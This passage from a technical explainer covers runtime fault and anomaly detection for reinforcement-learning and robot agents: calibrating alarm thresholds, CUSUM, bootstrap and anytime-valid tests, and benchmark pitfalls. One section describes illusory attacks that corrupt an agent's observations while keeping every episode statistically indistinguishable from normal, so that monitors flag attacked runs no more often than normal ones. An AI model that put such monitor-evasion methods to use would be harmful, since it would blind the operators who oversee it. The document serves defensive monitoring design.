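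The detection rate of zero under periodic drift is also hard to reconcile with the false alarms on Walker2d, which the detectors raised in 12 to 44% of episodes with almost no drift. They should have raised some alarms under periodic drift too, if only by accident. The preprint describes a correction that subtracts false alarms from the detection rate. This might explain the zeros, but the preprint doesn't specify whether the periodic results use it, and the code is not yet public.

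The experiments show that these detectors miss slow oscillations of up to 0.5, but not that the prediction errors lack the information needed to detect them. If an oscillation adds a sinusoid with an amplitude of $b$ standard deviations to independent prediction errors, a detector that keeps the errors' signs and looks for the right period needs about $21.6/b^2$ steps. For $b = 0.1$, that is roughly 2,200 steps, compared with more than 860,000 for a detector that uses the average squared error. A designer who doesn't know the period would have to search over many, which takes somewhat more data.

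### Too little time before the failure

Hopper fell over before most detectors had enough data. With a linear drift of 0.05 per step, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps. Drift was dangerous at intermediate speeds, because slower drift gave the detectors more time and very fast drift was obvious within a few steps.

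A shorter window would have helped only if the drift was already large. By the earlier formula, the smallest average shift detectable in 25 independent steps is 0.66 standard deviations, and it would be larger if the steps were correlated. For a robot this fragile, the operator may need a policy that tolerates sensor errors more than they need a better detector. Hong also recommends external monitoring.

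However, the policy was already weak, and Hopper fell in about half of its episodes even with almost no drift. A better-trained policy might have stayed up long enough for an alarm, so the result shows that a policy can fail before the detector responds but is little guide to how often this would happen in practice.

### When the record contains no evidence

In the formula for the minimum delay, the delay grows without limit as the divergence between normal and faulty data approaches zero. An attacker who controls the observations can try to bring about exactly that. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define a perfect illusory attack as one that harms the agent while its whole sequence of observations and actions keeps the same probability distribution as in normal operation:

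$$D\big(\rho_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, \rho_{\text{attacked}}\big) = 0$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution over entire episodes, not single steps, so a perfect illusory attack leaves both the single readings and their order normal. The correlated noise that PEDM missed also left single readings unchanged, but DEXTER could still detect it from their order.

If every record is exactly as likely under attack as in normal operation, no test on those records can tell the two apart. Any test amounts to a list of the records that raise an alarm, and the total probability of the records on that list is the same in both cases. The true-positive rate therefore equals the false-positive rate.

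Franzmeyer and colleagues tested such attacks against policies protected by PEDM with a CUSUM alarm, set to a false-positive rate of 3% per episode:

| Environment | Normal return | Return under attack | Normal episodes flagged | Attacked episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189.4 | −1,204.8 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Cart-Pole | 500.0 | 30.1 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,594.6 | 5.9 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
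| Hopper | 958.1 | 679.2 | 2.8% | 3.1% |

The detector flagged attacked episodes about as often as normal ones, as the theory requires. It flagged at least 95% of episodes under the strongest conventional attack in each environment. (The low false-positive rates also count against Hong's view that CUSUM is unsuitable for prediction errors. In Hong's tests it raised false alarms more than 95% of the time, but here, with a threshold set on normal episodes, it stayed near 3% on two of the same robots.)

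Staying hidden limited the damage an attacker could do. In all four environments, the strongest conventional attack reduced the return more than the perfect illusory attack did, and in Hopper the illusory attack reduced it by only 29%. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attacks that keep the divergence small instead of zero. The detector flagged at most 3.7% of these, but the proof doesn't cover them. A small divergence still leaves some evidence, which a different detector or a longer record might reveal.

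In one study, ten students did no better than the software. They judged 34% of normal videos suspicious, 32% of videos with a nearly undetectable attack, and 81% of videos with one of the conventional attacks.

The limit applies only to data under the attacker's control. HalfCheetah's return fell from about 2,595 to 6, so anyone measuring its progress with an independent sensor would have noticed immediately. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the agent receives no independent reward during operation, and they recommend protecting the observation channels themselves. For the lander, a ground radar that the attacker can't reach would help detection more than any better analysis of the lander's own readings.

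### Actions that still look plausible

An action can be wrong for the current situation and still look normal. In *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of unusual actions on three simulated robot tasks: steering between pillars, placing a can in a bin, and entering a code on a keypad. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but any policy that acts on old information would pose the same difficulty.

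Each policy chose ten actions at a time. The detector compared each group of ten with what an expert might do given the current camera image. It used a generative model trained to turn random numbers into expert actions, and ran the model backwards to estimate which random numbers would have produced the proposed actions. Strange actions lead back to more extreme numbers than ordinary actions do, so the anomaly score is the squared size of the estimated numbers.

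Sun and colleagues then disturbed the actions in four ways. The false-positive rate was 0.3% per group of actions.

| Disturbance | True-positive rate per group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Actions scaled up or down | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| Constant offset in one direction | 0.756 | 0.983 |
| Previous group of actions repeated | 0.344 | 0.780 |

Repeated actions made up about 66% of all misses according to the paper's appendix, or 69% according to its main text. They are hard to detect because each one repeats a sensible choice the policy made a moment earlier, and the scene has usually changed little since.

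Some of these misses didn't matter, because Sun and colleagues labelled every repeat as a fault, whether or not it did harm. They point out that in a smooth, continuous movement, the last ten actions may still suit the current scene. Overall, though, repeating 20 to 30% of the groups cut the success rate of nearly perfect policies to between 39 and 54%.

The detector did better on the repeats that mattered than you would expect from its 34%, at least in two of the tasks. When one of the correction methods altered only the groups that the detector flagged, success rose from 48 to 82% on the can task and from 54 to 82% on the keypad task. Success on the pillars task stayed at 39%, but correcting every group did no better, so the detector wasn't the reason for the lack of improvement.

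The anomaly score doesn't depend on the previous group of actions. Comparing each group with the one before it would catch the exact copies in this test without any learning, although it could also flag a robot that was deliberately holding still. This comparison would miss a policy that reacted half a second late with slightly different actions each time.

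## Setting the alarm threshold

A low threshold catches smaller faults and catches them sooner, but it also raises more false alarms. Operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. The designer therefore starts by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, and over what period.

### Per step, per episode or longer

Suppose the designer accepts a false-positive rate of 1% per step. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal lander flight of 500 steps would be

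$$1 - 0.99^{500} = 0.993$$

so nearly every flight would set off the alarm. Keeping the chance to 1% per flight would require a rate of about 0.002% per step, or one step in 50,000.

Successive steps are usually correlated, so false alarms tend to cluster. If the 500 correlated steps of a flight varied only as much as 25 independent ones, a false alarm rate of 1% per step would give a 22% chance of at least one false alarm per flight. Designers rarely know how strong the correlation is, so they can't reliably convert between per-step and per-flight rates with a formula. It is simpler to count false alarms from the start in the unit that matters to the operator, usually the episode.

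An episode can still be too short a period for setting the false alarm rate. At a rate of 1% per flight, a fleet that makes 200 flights a day averages two false alarms a day. For HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm per 50 episodes, which is about 0.1% per episode. Over 500 episodes, the chance of at least one false alarm would still reach about 40%.

### Calibrating on normal episodes

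The next step is to score normal episodes that the detector hasn't learned from. Scores on its own reference data are usually too low because the detector has adapted to that data. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a detector for language-model agents that handle airline and retail requests from simulated customers. Its AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.813 when they excluded each successful run from the reference data used to score it. They recommend expecting the lower figure in deployment.

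One way to set the threshold is to take a high percentile of all the step scores. With 30 held-out flights of 500 steps, the 99th percentile leaves 150 of the 15,000 scores above the threshold, a false-positive rate of 1% per step. The number of flights that raise an alarm depends on how those 150 scores are distributed. If they all come from one bumpy flight, only that flight raises an alarm, but if every flight contributes five, all 30 do.

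Another option is to set the threshold at the highest score in the held-out data. If a new normal flight is interchangeable with the 30 held-out ones, it has a 1 in 31 chance of containing the highest score of the 31, so the expected false-positive rate is 3.2% per flight. However, a single freak reading can set the threshold very high. This rule is also why PEDM raised its alarms so late in the lander benchmark.

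A limit on the share of normal episodes that raise an alarm is usually the better choice. The designer finds the highest score in each held-out episode and sets the threshold so that only the acceptable share of these maxima exceed it. With 199 episodes, a threshold at the second-highest maximum gives an expected rate of 2/200, or 1% per episode. Correlation between steps doesn't matter, because each episode contributes one number.

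Comparing a signal with normal episodes can greatly reduce missed failures, even when the signal itself stays the same. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested programs that AI agents had written to play games and manage a simulated online service, along with the runtime checks the agents had written for them. At first, a fixed rule raised an alarm when conditions had contradicted a check at least three times and more often than they had confirmed it. With this rule, the checks missed 52% of failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 55% in Kangaroo and 64% in the online service. Comparing the same checks with 20 normal episodes instead reduced the misses to 15%, 18% and 20%. However, the share of harmless changes that raised an alarm rose from 8% to 26% in Kangaroo, while it stayed at 23% in Seaquest.

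### CUSUM, and a reset that matters

CUSUM needs a threshold for its running sum instead of for single scores. If $A_t$ is the anomaly score at step $t$ and $\bar{A}$ is its average in normal operation, a simple version computes

$$S_t = \max(0, \; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A}), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds the threshold. The maximum resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. Without the reset, a stretch of unusually low scores would leave a negative balance that a later fault would first have to cancel.

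Suppose the normal average is 1.0, the threshold for the sum is 2, and a fault begins at step 5:

| Step | Score | Score minus average | Sum with reset | Sum without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | +0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.4 | +0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
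| 8 | 1.7 | +0.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at step 8. Both a one-step detector with a threshold of 1.8 and CUSUM without the reset would have missed the fault.

Many versions also subtract a small allowance at every step, typically half the shift the designer wants to catch. This keeps the sum near zero in normal operation, but the designer has to guess the size of the shift. The simple version needs no such guess, but its sum wanders further from zero the longer a normal episode lasts, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. A threshold calibrated on 200-step episodes would therefore be far too low for 800-step episodes, where the normal sums are about twice as large.

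Textbook formulas for the CUSUM threshold generally assume independent scores. When scores are correlated, the designer can instead run CUSUM on each held-out normal episode, record the largest sum, and set the threshold from the ranking of these sums. Nasvytis and colleagues do this for DEXTER+C, the DEXTER detector with a CUSUM alarm. They use half of the held-out data to estimate the average score and the other half to set the threshold, aiming for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes.

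Their published algorithm leaves out the reset during calibration but applies it at run time. This can push false alarms above the target, because the sum with the reset is never smaller than the sum without it. If $U_t$ is the sum without the reset, then

$$S_t = U_t - \min_{0 \le s \le t} U_s$$

At step 8 in the table, this gives 1.6 − (−0.7) = 2.3. If those eight steps had been a normal episode, calibration would have recorded 1.6 as the largest sum, but the same steps would have reached 2.3 at run time.

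For long episodes with independent scores, the theory of random walks predicts that the mismatch roughly doubles the false-positive rate, from 1% to 2% of episodes. The rate can increase far more if scores rise during a normal episode. Suppose they average 0.1 below the overall mean for 250 steps and 0.1 above it for the next 250. Ignoring noise, the sum without the reset falls to −25 and climbs back to zero, so calibration records a largest sum of zero. The sum with the reset reaches 25 in the same episode, so almost every normal episode would raise an alarm.

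Nasvytis and colleagues don't report the actual false-positive rate in their main results, so the size of the effect on DEXTER+C is unknown. Their released code may also differ from the printed algorithm. The remedy is to use the same formula in calibration as at run time. CUSUM can meet its target, as it did with PEDM in Franzmeyer and colleagues' tests.

### Resampling whole episodes

A monitor that looks back over many episodes needs a different kind of calibration because it repeatedly checks overlapping stretches of data. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor's reward test runs 40 times per episode with two window lengths, which makes 4,000 checks in 50 episodes. The Bonferroni correction, a standard safeguard, would divide the 5% false-alarm allowance by 4,000. This is far too strict because successive checks share most of their data and tend to raise false alarms together.

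Their solution is BFAR, the bootstrap that kept false alarms close to the 5% target in their reward tests. It draws whole episodes at random from the reference data, with replacement, and joins them into one simulated record. For HalfCheetah, the record has 100 episodes, 50 to fill the longer window and 50 to monitor. BFAR then runs every check on the record and keeps the smallest p-value. A p-value is the probability that normal data would look at least as bad. BFAR repeats this process many times and sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the smallest p-values. For example, if 50 of 1,000 simulated records had a smallest p-value below 0.0004, the live monitor would raise an alarm at any p-value below that value.

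BFAR keeps each episode whole, so it preserves any correlations between the rewards within it. The calculation took about 30 minutes on one processor core for each environment and test, and a designer needs to run it only once before deployment.

BFAR assumes that episodes are independent of one another. Suppose a week of strong wind lowers the rewards of 20 lander flights in a row. Even if the reference data include that week, BFAR scatters the windy flights through its simulated records and almost never places 20 together. The live monitor would probably raise a false alarm the next time such a week came. Resampling blocks of consecutive flights would keep the windy spells together, but it would require more reference data.

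### Tests that remain valid however long they run

BFAR's limit on false alarms covers a fixed number of episodes. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how long the run lasts. If a gambler starts with \$1, bets at fair odds and can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 1 in 20, whatever the betting strategy. The test's score is the money a gambler would have after betting this way against the hypothesis that everything is normal. The test raises an alarm when the score becomes too large to be plausible luck.

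*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to barrier certificates, which are used to prove that a system is safe. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a run that starts where $B$ is 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the safe region. When $B$ is a neural network trained on data, the last condition may be false from the start or become false when the environment changes.

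The monitor tests that condition by multiplying one factor per step:

$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \Big(1 + \lambda_{s-1}\big[B(x_s) - B(x_{s-1})\big]\Big)$$

Here $x_s$ is the state at step $s$, and $\lambda_{s-1}$ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must set before it receives $x_s$. Suppose $B$ is 0.10 and the bet is 4. If $B$ rises to 0.15, $M$ grows by a factor of 1.2, and if $B$ falls to 0.05, $M$ shrinks by a factor of 0.8. With a valid certificate, $M$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Limiting this chance to 5% therefore gives a threshold of 20.

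The size of the bets affects how many invalid certificates the monitor catches, but not the false-alarm limit. The adaptive rule of Cao, Wu and colleagues bets more when $B$ has recently been rising and nothing when it has mostly been falling. It also keeps the bet at or below $1/B$ so that $M$ can't become negative. A simpler rule always bets $1/B$, which makes $M$ equal to the current value of $B$ divided by its starting value. If $B$ starts at 0.2, it has to reach 4 before this rule raises an alarm, even though values of 1 already occur at the edge of safety.

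Both rules were tested on simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. The limit was 5% per run. Each pair of figures lists the adaptive rule first and the simpler one second.

| System | Starting points with an alarm rate above 5% | Highest alarm rate from any starting point |
|---|---|---|
| System 1, valid certificate | 0% / 0% | 0.9% / 4.8% |
| System 2, valid certificate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
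| System 2 with an added disturbance, certificate invalid | 82.1% / 18.1% | 92.0% / 100% |
| System 3, certificate invalid from the start | 79.0% / 24.0% | 96.3% / 69.4% |

Both rules stayed within the limit, as the proof implies. The adaptive rule detected invalid certificates from many more starting points, but it still missed them in many runs. With a stricter threshold early in the run, it raised an alarm in about 47% of runs on each of the two systems with invalid certificates.

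An alarm from this monitor means the certificate is no longer supported, but the system may still be safe. System 2 never left its safe region, even with the disturbance, so stopping it at an alarm would not have prevented any unsafe runs. On System 3, stopping at the alarm reduced the share of unsafe runs from 42.9% to 22.7%.

The largest improvement was for a robot arm that a pretrained model controlled using camera images and written instructions. The researchers introduced faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its workspace. Stopping at the alarm cut the unsafe runs from 83 of 180 (46.1%) to 19 (10.6%). To react quickly, they used a threshold that started at about 3.7 and rose to 10 during the run. By their theorem, this guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 27% per run, compared with at most 10% for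 a constant threshold of 10. The actual rate may have been well below 27%, since no fault-free run raised an alarm. With the constant threshold, 22.2% of the runs remained unsafe. In some of the missed cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

The guarantee also covers only one episode, because the monitor restarts from $M = 1$ each time. At 5% per episode, there could be five false alarms in every 100 normal episodes. An operator who wants a 5% limit for all 100 together can allow each episode 0.05%, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. Because evidence multiplies, if $M$ grows at a steady percentage rate after a fault, reaching 2,000 takes only about 2.5 times as long as reaching 20.

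This test doesn't work directly on most anomaly scores. The bets are fair only if the expected gain, given everything that has happened so far, is zero or less at every step, and a typical anomaly score has only a long-run average. For example, a lander's score may stay high for 20 steps after a harmless gust of wind, so a monitor that bet on another high score would win repeatedly in normal operation. A valid barrier certificate does provide a condition that holds at every step.

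Each method therefore limits something different and depends on a different assumption:

| Method | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile of step scores | The share of normal steps that raise an alarm | New normal steps follow the same distribution as the held-out ones |
| Ranking of each episode's highest score or CUSUM sum | The share of normal episodes that raise an alarm | New normal episodes are interchangeable with the held-out ones |
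| BFAR | The chance of a false alarm in a fixed number of episodes | Episodes are independent and come from the same distribution as the reference data |
| Anytime-valid test | The chance of any false alarm in an episode of any length | The tested condition holds at every normal step, given everything before it |

None of these methods limits the number of missed faults.

### How many alarms are real

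Even a well-calibrated detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 1% of episodes are faulty, and the detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 5% per episode. Of 10,000 episodes, 100 are faulty and the detector catches 95. The other 9,900 produce 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real.

With $\pi$ for the share of faulty episodes, $R$ for the true-positive rate and $F$ for the false-positive rate, the precision is

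$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi) F}$$

Reducing false alarms raises precision much more here than catching more faults does. If the detector caught every faulty episode, precision would rise only to 17%. If it still caught 95% but the false-positive rate fell to 0.5%, precision would rise to 66%.

Naagarajan and Streif found the same problem with their agents. At a false-positive rate of 10% per run, precision was 0.25 when 5% of runs failed and 0.06 when 1% did. They therefore suggest using the scores to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace human review.

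Harmless changes can make precision lower than the formula gives. Cao, Deng and Kersting also built a general monitor from 20 normal episodes per program. In Seaquest, Kangaroo and the online service, it raised alarms in at most 3% of unchanged episodes. But when the environment had changed and the program still worked, it raised alarms in 52 to 69% of cases.

Suppose 1,000 episodes include 10 with faults, 100 with a harmless change and 890 normal ones. A monitor that raised alarms on 60% of the harmless changes and 3% of the normal episodes would produce about 87 false alarms, 60 of them from harmless changes. Even if it caught 95% of the faults, only about one alarm in ten would indicate a fault. A designer who calibrated the threshold only on unchanged conditions would underestimate the number of false alarms. Including known harmless variation, such as different lighting or mild wind,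 in the reference data would help.

### Weighing misses, false alarms and delay

A precision of 16% may still be acceptable if a missed fault does much more damage than a false alarm. If each false alarm wastes one flight and each missed fault destroys a lander worth 100 flights, then catching the 95 faults saves the equivalent of 9,500 flights, while the false alarms waste 495.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, express part of this trade-off in a formula. Their monitor uses a robot policy's internal activations to estimate how much of a task remains, and raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule. They describe the aim of a monitor as minimising

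$$\text{FPR} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[T \mid \text{failed episode, detected}\big]$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate per episode, $T$ is the time of the alarm, and $\lambda$ sets how much delay matters.

This formula does not penalize missed failures, because it averages detection time only over detected failures. A monitor that caught one obvious failure early and missed nine others would score better than one that caught all ten a little later. In the paper's own tests, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the progress probe caught 64% of failures, on average 60% of the way through the episode. SAFE-MLP, a detector trained on recorded failures, caught 77%, on average 75% of the way through. The progress probe scores better under the formula for any positive $\lambda$, even though it missed more failures.

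This ranking reverses in favor of SAFE-MLP only if a miss is at least 1.5 times as bad as an alarm at the last step of the episode, so treating the two as equal isn't enough. That seems likely when a miss means a crash, but perhaps not when it means a dropped spoon.

A more complete formula gives misses their own cost:

$$\text{Cost per episode} = \pi\big[(1 - R)\,C_{\text{miss}} + R\,D\,C_{\text{delay}}\big] + (1 - \pi)\,F\,C_{\text{false}}$$

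Here $D$ is the average detection delay in steps for the faults that the detector catches. Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and each step of delay costs 0.1. The results for three invented thresholds are:

| Threshold | False-positive rate per episode | Faults caught | Average delay | Cost if 1% of episodes are faulty | Cost if 0.1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 99% | 10 steps | 0.218 | 0.202 |
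| Medium | 5% | 95% | 40 steps | 0.138 | 0.059 |
| High | 1% | 80% | 100 steps | 0.290 | 0.038 |
| No detector | 0% | 0% | – | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The medium threshold is best when 1% of episodes are faulty, and the high threshold when 0.1% are. At the 0.1% rate, the low threshold costs twice as much as having no detector.

The true-positive rate and the delay are hard to know in advance because they depend on which faults occur. A designer can estimate them by injecting faults in a simulator, then check whether the best threshold changes under different assumptions about fault rates and the harm from errors. A milder response to alarms, such as Xiong and colleagues' repair of suspect observations, makes false alarms less harmful and so lowers the best threshold.

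### Combining detectors

Different signals reveal different faults, so designers often run several detectors at once. If any one of them can raise the alarm, their false alarms add up. Two detectors that each raise a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes will together raise one in up to 2% of episodes, and five will do so in up to 5%. The total is lower when some of the false alarms occur in the same episodes. The same applies to a single detector run with both a short and a long window, which counts as two.

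Dividing the false-alarm allowance between the detectors keeps the total within the limit, with a moderate loss of sensitivity. For a one-step detector with normally distributed scores, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% per step raises the threshold from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations. A fault that shifts the scores by three standard deviations would then raise an alarm on 66% of steps instead of 75%.

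Calibrating the tests together is more efficient because it accounts for any overlap between them. BFAR does this for Greenberg and Mannor's mixed test by taking the smallest p-value across all three component tests and both windows, then setting one threshold for them all.

Naagarajan and Streif instead measure each signal in standard deviations from its average on successful runs and add the results with equal weights, so only the total needs a threshold. Using recorded failures to choose the weights improved the AUROC by just 0.003. Adding signals works well when a fault affects all of them. If three independent signals each rise by 2 standard deviations, their sum rises by 6/√3, or about 3.5, of its own standard deviations. But if one signal rises by 4 and the other two don't change, the sum rises by only about 2.3 and may stay below its threshold, even though a detector using that one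 signal would clearly have raised an alarm.

The system can raise an alarm only when two detectors agree, as in Römer and colleagues' method, where one detector looks for unfamiliar observations and the other for uncertain actions. Suppose each detector catches 95% of faults with a false-positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to agree catches 90% of faults with a false-positive rate of 0.25%. If 1% of episodes are faulty, the share of alarms that are real rises from 16% to 78%. But real detectors often make the same mistakes, which makes requiring agreement much less helpful. For example, an unusual but harmless gust of wind might set off both.

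### How much reference data, and for how long

The number of held-out episodes limits how low a false-positive rate the designer can set. With 20 episodes, even a threshold set at their highest score gives an expected rate of 1 in 21, or 4.8% per episode. An expected rate of 1% requires at least 99 episodes.

That is only an average over possible sets of reference data. A designer who collected 99 unusually calm flights would set the threshold too low. With the maximum rule and 99 episodes, the actual false-positive rate is above 3% about one time in 20. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%, the designer needs 299 episodes.

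Ranking episodes from most to least suspicious can require far less data than setting an alarm threshold. Naagarajan and Streif report that calibration remained stable when they reduced the number of successful runs from 21 to five. But five runs can't reliably support their target false-positive rate of 10%, because a new normal run has a 1 in 6 chance of scoring higher than all of them.

A calibration procedure that works in one setting can also fail in another. Cao, Deng and Kersting developed the rules of their general monitor on Seaquest, then applied them elsewhere without modification. In the survival game Craftax, the monitor raised alarms on 68% of unchanged days, even though it had learned from 20 normal episodes, as it had in Seaquest. Checking the threshold on fresh normal episodes would have revealed the problem before deployment.

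Reference data also go out of date. Suppose a new sensor raises the normal anomaly score by half a standard deviation. A threshold that used to give false alarms on 1% of steps now gives them on 3.4%. If the new sensor instead lowers the score by the same amount, false alarms fall to 0.2% of steps, but a fault that raises the score by three standard deviations now triggers an alarm on only 57% of steps, down from 75%.

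Some signals are much more sensitive than others to changes in the agent's environment. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the language model that played the customer, the AUROC of a detector based on the conversation's text dropped from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of a detector based on the agent's internal activations rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. They also found that reference data from one agent did not work for another and did not transfer cleanly between tasks, so they recommend calibrating separately for each deployment and rechecking regularly.

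An operator can use the alarm rate as a warning. With a target of 1% per episode, 200 normal flights should produce about two false alarms. Eight or more would occur by chance in only about one of every 900 sets of 200 flights, so a count that high would suggest either a real fault or an outdated threshold. The absence of alarms is much weaker evidence of a problem, because it has a 13% chance even when the threshold is exactly right.

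Recalibration can make the detector miss a fault that develops gradually. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a month and the operator recalibrates on the latest data every month, each new set of reference data looks almost the same as the last. After ten months, the sensor is off by one standard deviation and the detector classifies its readings as normal. The operator should keep the original reference data, compare each new set with both the original and the previous set, and have people check that the new episodes were successful. A few unnoticed failures may not do much harm, since Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector remained useful when about 30% of its calibration runs were failures.

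## Testing a detector

Designers usually test a detector by introducing faults and checking which ones it catches. The details of the test can greatly change how good the detector looks. In OOD-RL-Bench, the lander benchmark that Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, one detector's average AUROC on the same faulty flights is 0.901 under one way of comparing scores and 0.539 under another.

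The benchmark tests eight detectors on nine faults, with 20 faulty flights per fault.

### Scores that rise with time

Scores that drift upwards during a normal episode can inflate a detector's AUROC, as they could in Haider and colleagues' tests. The problem is worse when every fault starts at the same step. If the first 166 steps of every episode are labelled normal and the remaining 334 faulty, a detector that only outputs the step number gets an AUROC of 1.0, even if no fault was introduced.

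Mittag and colleagues therefore pair each faulty flight with a normal flight that has the same random seed. They compare the scores from the faulty flights from step 166 onwards with the scores from the normal flights at the same steps. The step number takes the same values in both sets, so its AUROC as a detection score falls to 0.5.

The detector that dropped from 0.901 to 0.539 measures Lyapunov divergence, which is how quickly similar paths separate. It takes a short stretch of the flight, finds the most similar stretch in the reference data, and measures how far apart the two are a few steps later. The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the distance has grown, so growth from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.69. These scores are higher late in a normal flight than early in it, which accounts for most of the detector's apparent skill. When the researchers scored normal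 flights as if a fault had begun at step 166, the detector had an AUROC of 0.812.

PEDM fell only from 0.935 to 0.874 and was still the best of the eight detectors on average. Drift can also make the simple comparison understate a detector's performance. For example, the density detector had an AUROC of 0.376 on normal flights, which means its scores tend to fall as a flight goes on.

The benchmark also reports a quick correction for drift, which subtracts the AUROC on normal flights from the simple AUROC and adds 0.5. This gives 0.589 for the Lyapunov detector, fairly close to the matched result. But a perfect detector with the same drift would get 1 − 0.812 + 0.5 = 0.688, and PEDM would get about 0.76 instead of 0.874. Mittag and colleagues sensibly use the correction only to diagnose drift, not to rank detectors.

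The matched comparison can understate how well a detector separates faulty from normal behavior, because it compares every faulty score with every normal score from the last 334 steps, not just with the score from the same step. For example, if a detector outputs the step number and adds 10 whenever there is a fault, comparing scores from the same step would reveal the fault every time. The benchmark's AUROC would be only 0.53, because the scores drift by much more than 10 over those 334 steps.

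The benchmark also calculates the AUROC for each flight separately and then averages the results, which can overstate a detector's performance. Suppose one flight scores 1 when normal and 2 when faulty, and another scores 3 when normal and 4 when faulty. Each flight has an AUROC of 1, but pooling them gives 0.75 because the first flight's faulty score is lower than the second's normal score. An operator has to use one threshold for all flights and has no undisturbed version of the current flight for comparison, so the pooled AUROC is closer to what the operator would experience.

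### Which faults, and how severe

The table gives the detector with the highest matched AUROC for each fault. The false-positive rates assume a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delays are measured at each detector's own threshold, with a missed flight counted as 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
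| Noise on all readings | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Rolling statistics | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine | Density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45.3 |
| Movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297.3 |
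| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334.0 |
| Scaling that grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326.1 |

Four of the nine faults are so easy that the best detector makes almost no mistakes on them. The average of the nine best AUROCs is 0.893, but it drops to 0.810 without those four faults. The same detectors would have had a higher average on a benchmark with more sensor noise and fewer engine faults.

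Severity matters just as much. To scale up the lander's movements, the researchers multiply each change in its state by $1 + 1.5\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the severity. They tested PEDM on this fault at five levels:

| Severity | Movements multiplied by | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
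| 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The average AUROC is 0.66 over the two mildest levels and 0.90 over the two most severe. A researcher could accurately report either figure as PEDM's performance on scaled movements. The 0.927 in the main results matches the most severe level, where the lander moves more than twice as far per step as it should. The 0.608 is more relevant to a designer worried about slow wear.

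The best summary weights each severity by how often the operator expects it. If nine faults in ten had a severity of 0.10 and the rest 0.80, PEDM's average would be 0.64. The paper gives a severity sweep only for PEDM on this fault, so it doesn't show whether PEDM would still lead on milder faults. It might not, because in Nasvytis and colleagues' Cart-Pole tests PEDM beat DEXTER on severely scaled actions but lost to it on slightly scaled ones.

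### A good ranking with poor alarms

On scaled movements, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 but a mean delay of 297 steps out of a possible 334. The rolling-statistics detector had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but raised its first alarm after an average of 26.9 steps. Most operators would prefer it, as long as it didn't also raise many more false alarms.

Counting a missed flight as the maximum delay makes such averages hard to interpret. A mean of 297.3 steps over 20 flights could mean that PEDM missed 17 flights and caught the other three after an average of 89 steps, or that it caught all 20, each about 297 steps late. An operator would treat these two detectors very differently, so a test should report the share of flights caught and, separately, the delay on those flights. For the fault that acts only when the main engine fires, the mean is 334.0, the maximum delay, so PEDM missed every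 flight.

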